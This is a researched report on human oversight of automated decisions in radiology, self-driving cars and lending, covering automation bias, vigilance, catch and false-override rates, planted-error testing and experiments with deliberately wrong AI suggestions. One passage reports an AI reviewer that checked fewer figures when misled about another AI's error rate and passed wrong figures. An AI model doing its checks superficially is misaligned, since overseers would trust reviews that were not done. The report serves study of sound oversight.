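# Human-in-the-loop oversight in healthcare, autonomous vehicles and finance: where it suits and where it fails

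## What does "human in the loop" mean in a clinic, a car and a bank?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means giving a person the chance to check, approve or change what an automated system decides. Hospitals use it with software that reads scans, carmakers with cars that steer themselves, and banks with software that scores borrowers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human was there to authorise a grave action, and in machine learning the human supplied labels and feedback to train the model. People now use the phrase for all of these jobs, so it means little unless they also say what the human does.

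A radiologist opens a head scan on which software has outlined a possible bleed and given a probability. The radiologist reads the images, looks up why the patient came in, and signs a report. On a motorway, a driver sits behind the wheel while the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance from the lorry ahead. In a bank, a loan officer reviews an application with a low credit score and a recommendation to decline, and must decide whether to approve it.

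### In, on and over the loop

The radiologist and the loan officer are *in the loop* because a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The driver is *on the loop* because the system acts by itself while the driver watches and can intervene. The bank also has staff *over the loop*, who set rules and limits and review results in aggregate, not case by case. They choose the score below which the software automatically declines an application, and every few months they check how many loans went bad.

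Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. The difference is easy to miss. On a widely used scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. An inattentive human therefore blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

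One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the braking only through a sensitivity setting chosen beforehand. Baum and Laux class such settings as a type of on-the-loop control. Under the three-way division, they are over-the-loop control because they cannot change the case at hand.

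According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), control in the loop is the strongest and slowest of the three, and it turns into rubber-stamping when cases pile up. Control on the loop keeps the system's speed but relies on attention that fades. Control over the loop can handle any volume but detects harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining them according to what is at stake, which in a bank could mean approving small loans automatically and requiring a person's signature above a set amount. A signature alone guarantees little, though. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. This is called *nominal review*, which exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

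Cars have their own vocabulary for this. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), and three of them recur in any discussion of oversight:

- **Level 2 (partial automation):** the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car where needed.
- **Level 3:** the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
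- **Level 4:** the car does all the driving under limited conditions and also handles its own failures, so nobody has to intervene.

SAE International classes a person in the driver's seat at Level 4 as a passenger. Staff elsewhere may still give *remote assistance*, supplying information or suggesting a path while the car's software keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to continue. The levels describe who is responsible for each task, but they are not evidence that a driver can do the monitoring assigned at Level 2.

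### How the three jobs differ

| | Radiologist | Driver | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Usually minutes | Seconds or less | Minutes to days |
| Information beyond the system's | Patient's history, earlier scans, a call to the ward | Little: mostly the same road, seen with human eyes | The applicant's own account, if the officer asks for it |
| Number of cases | Many separate scans per shift | One unbroken stream, nearly all of it uneventful | Many separate applications |
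| Undoing an error | Sometimes, if a later look comes soon enough | Not after a collision | Often, by reconsidering the application |
| Learning the right answer | Later, for patients who have follow-up | Almost at once | After months or years for loans granted; rarely for loans refused |

The row on information probably matters most. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw can only repeat its work, and may do it worse if the software is good at it. A radiologist who knows that the patient had surgery last week can explain a shadow that the software could not.

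Outsiders tend to overlook the last row. A driver knows immediately when the car drifts out of its lane, but a loan officer who wrongly turns someone down gets no such signal, because a loan that the bank never made cannot default or be repaid. The officer can work for twenty years without finding out which refusals were mistakes, and so may learn less from experience than it might seem.

### What the reviewer is there to do

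Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what that person is for. They list nine possible roles, some of them cynical, such as preserving a job or proving that somebody did something. Four of these roles come up often in medicine, driving and lending.

One role for the human is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. It sent out questionnaires, often to mailboxes nobody was checking, and when no answer came the agency began taking people's wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was lower but still 44%. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean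 measure of what review achieved.

Another purpose of human oversight is to supply context the software lacks. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. The software has not malfunctioned, and testing it on typical patients would not reveal the problem because the assumption is right for them.

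Reviewers also give people a hearing. Someone refused a mortgage may want to explain their case to a person and hear the reasons for the refusal, even if the decision doesn't change. But Crootof and colleagues cite survey research in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. There is therefore a risk that a human reviewer makes a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons they give have little to do with how the system reached it.

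Finally, someone should answer for the outcome. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair when they have the power, information and time to decide. For reviewers who lack these, Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang. A "liability sponge" is a person who takes the blame for something they could not have prevented. A "moral crumple zone" is a person whose blame protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect those inside.

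A reviewer can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A loan officer who listens patiently, explains the refusal and follows the score every time gives the applicant a hearing but catches no errors. A radiologist can correct the software's report without ever meeting the patient. A driver may be legally answerable for a swerve even with only half a second to react. The purposes also compete for time, because a proper hearing takes longer than a glance at a score. Evidence therefore can't settle whether the human helps until we specify which purpose we mean.

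### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and flight decks where engineers had automated normal running and kept an operator for emergencies. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

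Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who used to run the plant by hand but has since only monitored it may be a beginner again when they have to take over. They will also need more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong, and a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to act on an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

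Watching is no easier, and Bainbridge drew on earlier laboratory work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deepest objection is that a firm that installs a computer because it decides better than people do, and then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are right, has given that person "an impossible task". Better automation also gives the operator less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

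Bainbridge proposed remedies that depend on how much time a failure leaves. If it leaves several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut the process down. If it leaves less, responses practised on a realistic simulator can gain time. If it comes without warning and leaves only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By that standard, the driver has the worst of the three jobs. The radiologist has a better one than Bainbridge's operators, because a radiologist who reads every scan still practises the skill that the review demands.

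*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a definition from earlier psychological work that separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a loan officer rejects a sound borrower because of a low score. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias among clinicians is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal.

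Experts and novices alike check automated systems less often than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, summarises research suggesting that people are more prone to it when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

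*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they monitor for them. Research on it began with Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first fifteen minutes, after which performance levels off, and that it is more likely when the task is undemanding and the events are rare. The size of the decline varies; *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a paper on air traffic controllers, cites a 15% drop in detection over half an hour of a monotonous task. The evidence from driving is more mixed. In the simulator experiment in *Mind the road*, reactions to hazards showed no overall change with time, though they slowed slightly under partial automation and stayed steady in manual driving.

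A driver is exposed to both automation bias, which affects people while they are looking at a case, and vigilance decrement, which affects them while they are waiting for one. A loan officer is at little risk of vigilance decrement because every application requires a decision.

*Deskilling*, the loss of a person's own ability at a task after relying on automation for it, happens over a longer period. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is about AI agents, software that carries out many steps on its own, and it draws on studies of several kinds of work, so it does not establish how quickly any given profession loses its skill. They add that newcomers may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, but their successors would not have that manual experience.

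### The case for these three sectors

Even so, there is a serious argument for human review in healthcare, driving and finance. A missed bleed can kill and a wrongly refused loan can lose a family a house, so a reviewer who catches only a few such errors may be worth the salary. Radiologists and loan officers are also experts who could do the work without the software, and most drivers have passed a driving test. People in these fields already answer for their decisions to courts, licensing boards and financial regulators, so human review fits into existing systems of accountability.

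Another argument for human oversight is that designers cannot foresee every condition in which software will run. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, gives the example of a car that depends on road markings, which may be worn or missing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that human judgement becomes essential in such situations, provided the person has enough time to react and controls that work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave, and would judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

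High stakes, qualifications and legal duties in a sector are good reasons to want a reviewer who catches mistakes, but they do not show that the reviewer catches them. A trained cardiologist can still be misled by a reassuring screen at the end of a long shift, and a driver who is legally liable still has only half a second to react. Better evidence would be a high *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, together with a low *false override rate*, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

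## When does a human reviewer make decisions better, and how can that be measured?

Review helps when a reviewer corrects more errors than they add. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the reviewer catches its errors, and how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions.

### The error rate after review

Take a system that is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person who reviews every case with a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*. Wrong outputs make up *e* of all cases, and the reviewer fails to correct a share 1 − *c* of them, which leaves *e*(1 − *c*). Right outputs make up 1 − *e* of all cases, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review, *E*, is the sum of the two:

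**E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f**

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, this happens:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 28 or 29 | 53 or 54 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

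Review cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.7% for one system, but the same reviewer raises it from 1% to about 3.5% for a more accurate one. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in every 1,000 outputs the more accurate system leaves only 10 errors to catch and 990 correct outputs to spoil. However good the system becomes, at least 3% of the final decisions will be wrong, because the reviewer spoils 3% of correct outputs.

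Review lowers the error rate when the errors caught, *ec*, outnumber the errors added, (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens when *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%.

The formula assumes that every case has one right answer and that a person reviews every case. If the reviewer notices an error but replaces it with a different wrong answer, the error counts as uncaught. The two least realistic assumptions are that all errors are equally bad and that *c* and *f* stay the same however often the system is wrong.

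### When one mistake costs more than the other

Let *A* be the harm from leaving a system error in place and *B* the harm from a false override. Review reduces total harm when *ecA* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fB*. For the system with a 1% error rate, that happens when an uncaught error is more than about six times as harmful as a false override, even though review more than triples the number of errors. For the system with a 10% error rate, review reduces the number of errors but increases total harm if a false override is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as an uncaught error.

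In medicine, the balance can change with what the software reports. If it finds no bleed on a head scan, an uncaught error is a missed bleed and a false override is an unnecessary follow-up. If it reports a bleed, an uncaught error is an unnecessary follow-up and a false override is a missed bleed. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. The reviewer from the table should then check "no bleed" results if more than 0.3% of them are wrong, but should be allowed to dismiss alarms only if more than about 55% of them are false. The 55% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because most alarms can be false when few patients have a bleed. A hospital should do the calculation separately for each type of result.

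The reviewer's time matters too, even if they never spoil a correct output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

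### Why the catch rate falls as the system improves

A better system may leave only the errors that people find hardest to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found this with face recognition software, which scores how alike two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a set threshold. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with some true matches.

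The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings, where the software wrongly matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They missed 21% at the strictest settings, where it wrongly matched between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The miss rate rose because the people in the remaining pairs looked more alike. Automation bias can't explain the increase, because the volunteers never saw the software's verdict.

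Catching 79% of false matches is still impressive, but the volunteers also failed to accept a third of the true ones. If that rate held for all true matches, review would reduce total errors only where more than about 30% of the matches sent to reviewers were false. The real threshold is probably much lower, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest true matches and showed three times as many false matches as true ones, which may have made people suspicious. They also found that the share of false matches people missed varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. An organisation that plans to rely on reviewers could therefore choose the algorithm whose mistakes people spot most easily.

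Effort may fall as well. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who sensibly weighs time against risk checks less as the system improves, so the share of all outputs that contain a missed error stays the same. With the costs given above, the reviewer would catch 92% of errors from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 58% from one that is wrong 2% of the time. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people. When told that the AI drafting financial briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

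A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs, so the catch rate and the false override rate are linked. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, treats checking as a signal detection problem. It separates a reviewer's willingness to override from their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Only greater ability improves one rate without worsening the other. Psychologists measure this ability by converting both rates into positions on a normal curve and taking the difference, called *d′*. For a reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%, *d′* is 1.88.

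The same theory gives the best threshold for overriding. If missing an error and overriding a right output are equally harmful, the evidence should be at least as many times likelier under a wrong output than a right one as there are right outputs for each wrong one. The threshold is therefore 9 to 1 for a system with a 10% error rate and 99 to 1 for a system with a 1% error rate. If the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, the reviewer in the table is close to the best threshold for the first system, which would lower the error rate to 7.5% instead of 7.7%. For the second system, the best threshold would catch only about 7% of errors and cut the error rate from 1% to 0.97%. Telling this reviewer to override less often would prevent the damage but achieve little else, because a larger improvement would require information that the system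 lacks.

### Sending a person only the doubtful cases

*Selective referral* avoids much of this problem by sending a person only the cases the system is more likely to get wrong. If the system has a chance *p* of being wrong on a case, review changes that chance to *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is the earlier formula applied to a single case, so the break-even point is the same. A case should go to the reviewer when *p* exceeds *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 5.7% for the reviewer in the table.

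In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 10 are wrong. Fifty of the cases look doubtful, and each of these has a 15% chance of being wrong, so they contain 7.5 of the errors on average. Reviewing only those 50 leaves about 7.5 errors across all 1,000 cases, compared with 10 if nobody reviews anything and 35 if someone reviews everything. The reviewer also has more time for each case, because they read only one in twenty.

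In one image classification experiment, software estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, and assigned the person the images they seemed more likely than the software to get right. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the software alone and 67% for people alone. A mammography trial took a related approach, using software to select which scans needed a second reader.

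An organisation can also match the number of referrals to the reviewers it has. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds, so that the system accepts high-scoring cases, rejects low-scoring ones and sends those in between to a person. An organisation can choose the thresholds that give the most correct decisions for a fixed amount of review, or it can weight each type of error. However, the framework counts false positives only among the cases that the system accepts by itself, so it in effect assumes that reviewers never make one. If *f* were zero, it would be worth reviewing any case that the system had even a slight chance of getting wrong.

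Selective referral depends on knowing which cases are doubtful. If the system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 50 referred cases are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, and they contain half an error on average. The reviewer introduces more errors than that by changing correct outputs, so the total rises from 10 errors to about 11. The other 9.5 original errors never reach a reviewer. Selective referral also fails when a system is highly confident in its worst mistakes, because those cases are not referred.

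*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states this requirement mathematically: the rule for referring cases must distinguish between them finely enough to identify those a person would decide better. This is harder than producing confidence scores that are accurate on average. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), most systems can't accurately detect their own limits and so may not hand over when they should. One safeguard is to also send reviewers a random sample of the cases in which the system is confident. This may add a few errors, but it lets an organisation find out if its confidence scores are misleading.

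### Better than the system, or no worse than the person?

Decisions made with human review can be compared with those of the software alone or the person alone, and an arrangement can pass one test but fail the other. If the software could safely and legally run alone, the reviewed decisions have to be more accurate than the software's own. If a doctor or loan officer would make the decision in any case, the person and software together should do no worse than the person unaided.

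*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

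| The combination compared with | All results | Where AI was better alone | Where people were better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than people alone. Their average advantage over AI alone is uncertain (interval −0.03 to 0.62) and combines two opposite results. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, as it was in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

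The second group of experiments matters most for oversight, because an organisation has most reason to automate a decision when the system makes it better than its staff do. In those experiments, the person and system together outperformed the unaided person but did not outperform the system alone. A hospital and a software vendor could therefore both quote the results accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether the doctor was useful, depending on which comparison they used.

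In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews and classified birds with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so the difference between the two combined scores came entirely from *c* and *f*. To reach 90% on birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

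In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the evidence is relevant to human-in-the-loop review. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. But results varied enormously, and chance could not explain about 98% of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic or bank. There were signs that journals favoured studies in which people with AI outperformed people alone, which may have inflated the +0.64.

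The experiments are also getting old, as AI has improved greatly since June 2023. If the pattern still holds, more tasks will now fall into the group where adding a person reduced accuracy. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from experiments with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and others came from experiments with students and doctors. The type of participant made no significant difference, but researchers mostly designed their own tasks and software, which may not resemble real work. Most studies also used a single measure of performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may still be worth having if they prevent rare but disastrous errors, as the calculation that weights some errors more heavily than others would suggest.

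### Reviewers who learn whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

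Conditions with this feedback had an average effect of +0.12 relative to the better of the person or AI alone, compared with −0.17 for conditions without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, but its interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its outputs, with an effect of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that explanations help only once people have learned which ones to believe.

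The evidence that feedback helps is promising but far from settled. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Only 24 effect sizes combined feedback with explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and note that feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt. That is a problem for loan officers, who seldom learn which refusals were mistakes.

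### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

Michelle Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the announcement of the meta-analysis, that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems". The figure most of them can get easily is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that reviewers leave unchanged. Here are three reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong:

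| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error and nothing else | 99% | 0 |
| Approves everything without looking | 100% | 10 |
| Overrides 10 cases at random | 99% | About 20 |

The first and third reviewers agree with the system equally often, although one is perfect and the other doubles the number of errors. A high agreement rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it, and a low rate may mean that the reviewer is catching errors or adding them.

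*Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject every candidate the software scores "red". The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated. The manager's rate of agreement with the software on them would be 100%.

ICO's *Human review* recommends that reviewers record a reason for each override. A second person can then check whether the override was right. But a log of overrides omits the errors that both the system and the reviewer missed. To count those, an organisation needs to know the right answer independently of both.

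### Planting errors

The simplest way to test a reviewer against a known right answer is to plant errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again without it. Real bombs are so rare that without planted ones an airport would have almost no evidence of how well its staff detect them.

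Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether airport screeners' scores at detecting planted images reflected real differences in skill. They analysed about 1.2 million images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variation came from real differences and the rest from chance. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, the scores also predicted which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

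A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression of a screener, but Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before the result affects anyone's job. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 images and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390.

Planted errors can make reviewers seem better than they are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners judged 600 planted images. Based on their ratings, 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray. A screener can catch these images by noticing that they look fake. People also detect common targets better than rare ones, so a test full of planted errors will overstate how many errors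 a reviewer catches on an ordinary day. Planting a few errors all the time avoids this problem and may also keep reviewers alert.

To test its reviewers, a hospital could give them old scans with confirmed diagnoses after removing the software's mark or moving it to the wrong place. A bank could do the same with past applications and a wrong recommendation. Someone must withdraw each planted case before it affects a patient or customer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies only when this won't harm individuals or the reviewer's performance. That condition rules out planting errors in a car on a motorway, so tests of drivers need a simulator or a closed track.

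The airport system records only hits and misses, which gives *c* but not *f*. Measuring *f* requires planted cases in which the system is right, and some of them should look wrong at first glance. A test that scores only the errors people catch would give full marks to someone who overrode everything, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that such a test rewards suspicion.

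The number of planted cases matters too. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is roughly 50% to 69%. That is often precise enough, but the false override rate needs a larger test because it is small and the break-even point is sensitive to it. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 3 of 100 correct outputs, the interval for the true rate is 1% to 8.5%. Even if the catch rate is exactly 60%, this puts the break-even error rate between 2% and 12%. With 30 wrong overrides in 1,000 correct outputs, the range narrows to about 3% to 7%.

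### Second reviews and outcomes

In a *blind second review*, another expert decides a sample of real cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include cases where the system and the first reviewer agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling, for example, 10% of logged decisions, both positive and negative.

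Second review works well for estimating *e* and *f* because real cases supply plenty of correct outputs. It works less well for *c*. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 cases contains only about 10 errors, far too few to measure what share a reviewer catches. Planted errors provide the additional cases needed. Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with 3% of correct decisions, they will report about 30 false errors alongside the 10 real ones, so someone has to settle each disagreement with better evidence.

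Showing that a system is good enough to run without review means checking many cases. Lijo uses a statistical rule of thumb in which three divided by an error rate gives the number of cases that must be checked, with no errors found, to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 cases. A bank that changes its software or starts lending to a different group of customers would have to repeat the check.

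*Outcome follow-up* means waiting to see what happens. A bleed that everybody missed may show up on a later scan, and a borrower may stop paying. This evidence doesn't rely on another reviewer's opinion, but it comes late and can mislead. A loan with a 5% chance of default may have been sound even if the borrower defaults, so a bank needs to compare large groups of loans instead of judging each one by how it ended. The bank also can't tell whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a small random sample of them and accepts the losses.

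None of these methods measures how well staff would perform unaided. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing staff without the system, which provides that baseline. The first test should take place before the organisation introduces the software. If staff lose skill after years of relying on it, their unaided scores will fall, and staff and software together could pass the "no worse than the unaided person" test only because the staff have become worse.

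## Do clinicians catch an AI's diagnostic mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's diagnostic mistakes and miss many. How many they miss depends on the task, their experience and how the AI presents its answer. Researchers measure this by planting errors in the AI's suggestions. Some experiments also test remedies, such as asking clinicians for their own opinion before they see the AI's.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

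In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

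| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the Radiological Society of North America's announcement of the study, reports that the very experienced group had more than 15 years' practice on average. They still caught fewer than half of the errors. All three groups also misgraded about a fifth of the images for which the software's suggestion was correct. At those rates, the very experienced radiologists would improve on the software only if it was wrong in more than about 28% of cases, and the inexperienced ones only if it was wrong in more than half.

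Radiologists would probably do better in a real clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the software's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also never graded the images without suggestions, so some of their wrong grades may have had nothing to do with the advice. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in routine screening.

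Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers spent less time looking at those cancers. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the cases were chosen to contain many AI errors. But the result suggests that an unmarked scan can also mislead readers, because they may search it less carefully.

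Experience seems to help more with false alarms than with missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible, because an expert can examine a marked spot and dismiss it but has no mark to check when the software misses an aneurysm.

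A clinician can read a scan correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with radiology trainees. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate of cancer risk was wrong but the trainee chose the correct BI-RADS grade, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A hospital that audited only the grades would miss errors like these.

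### Physicians who had training in AI

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, present a harder problem than a mark on a scan because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

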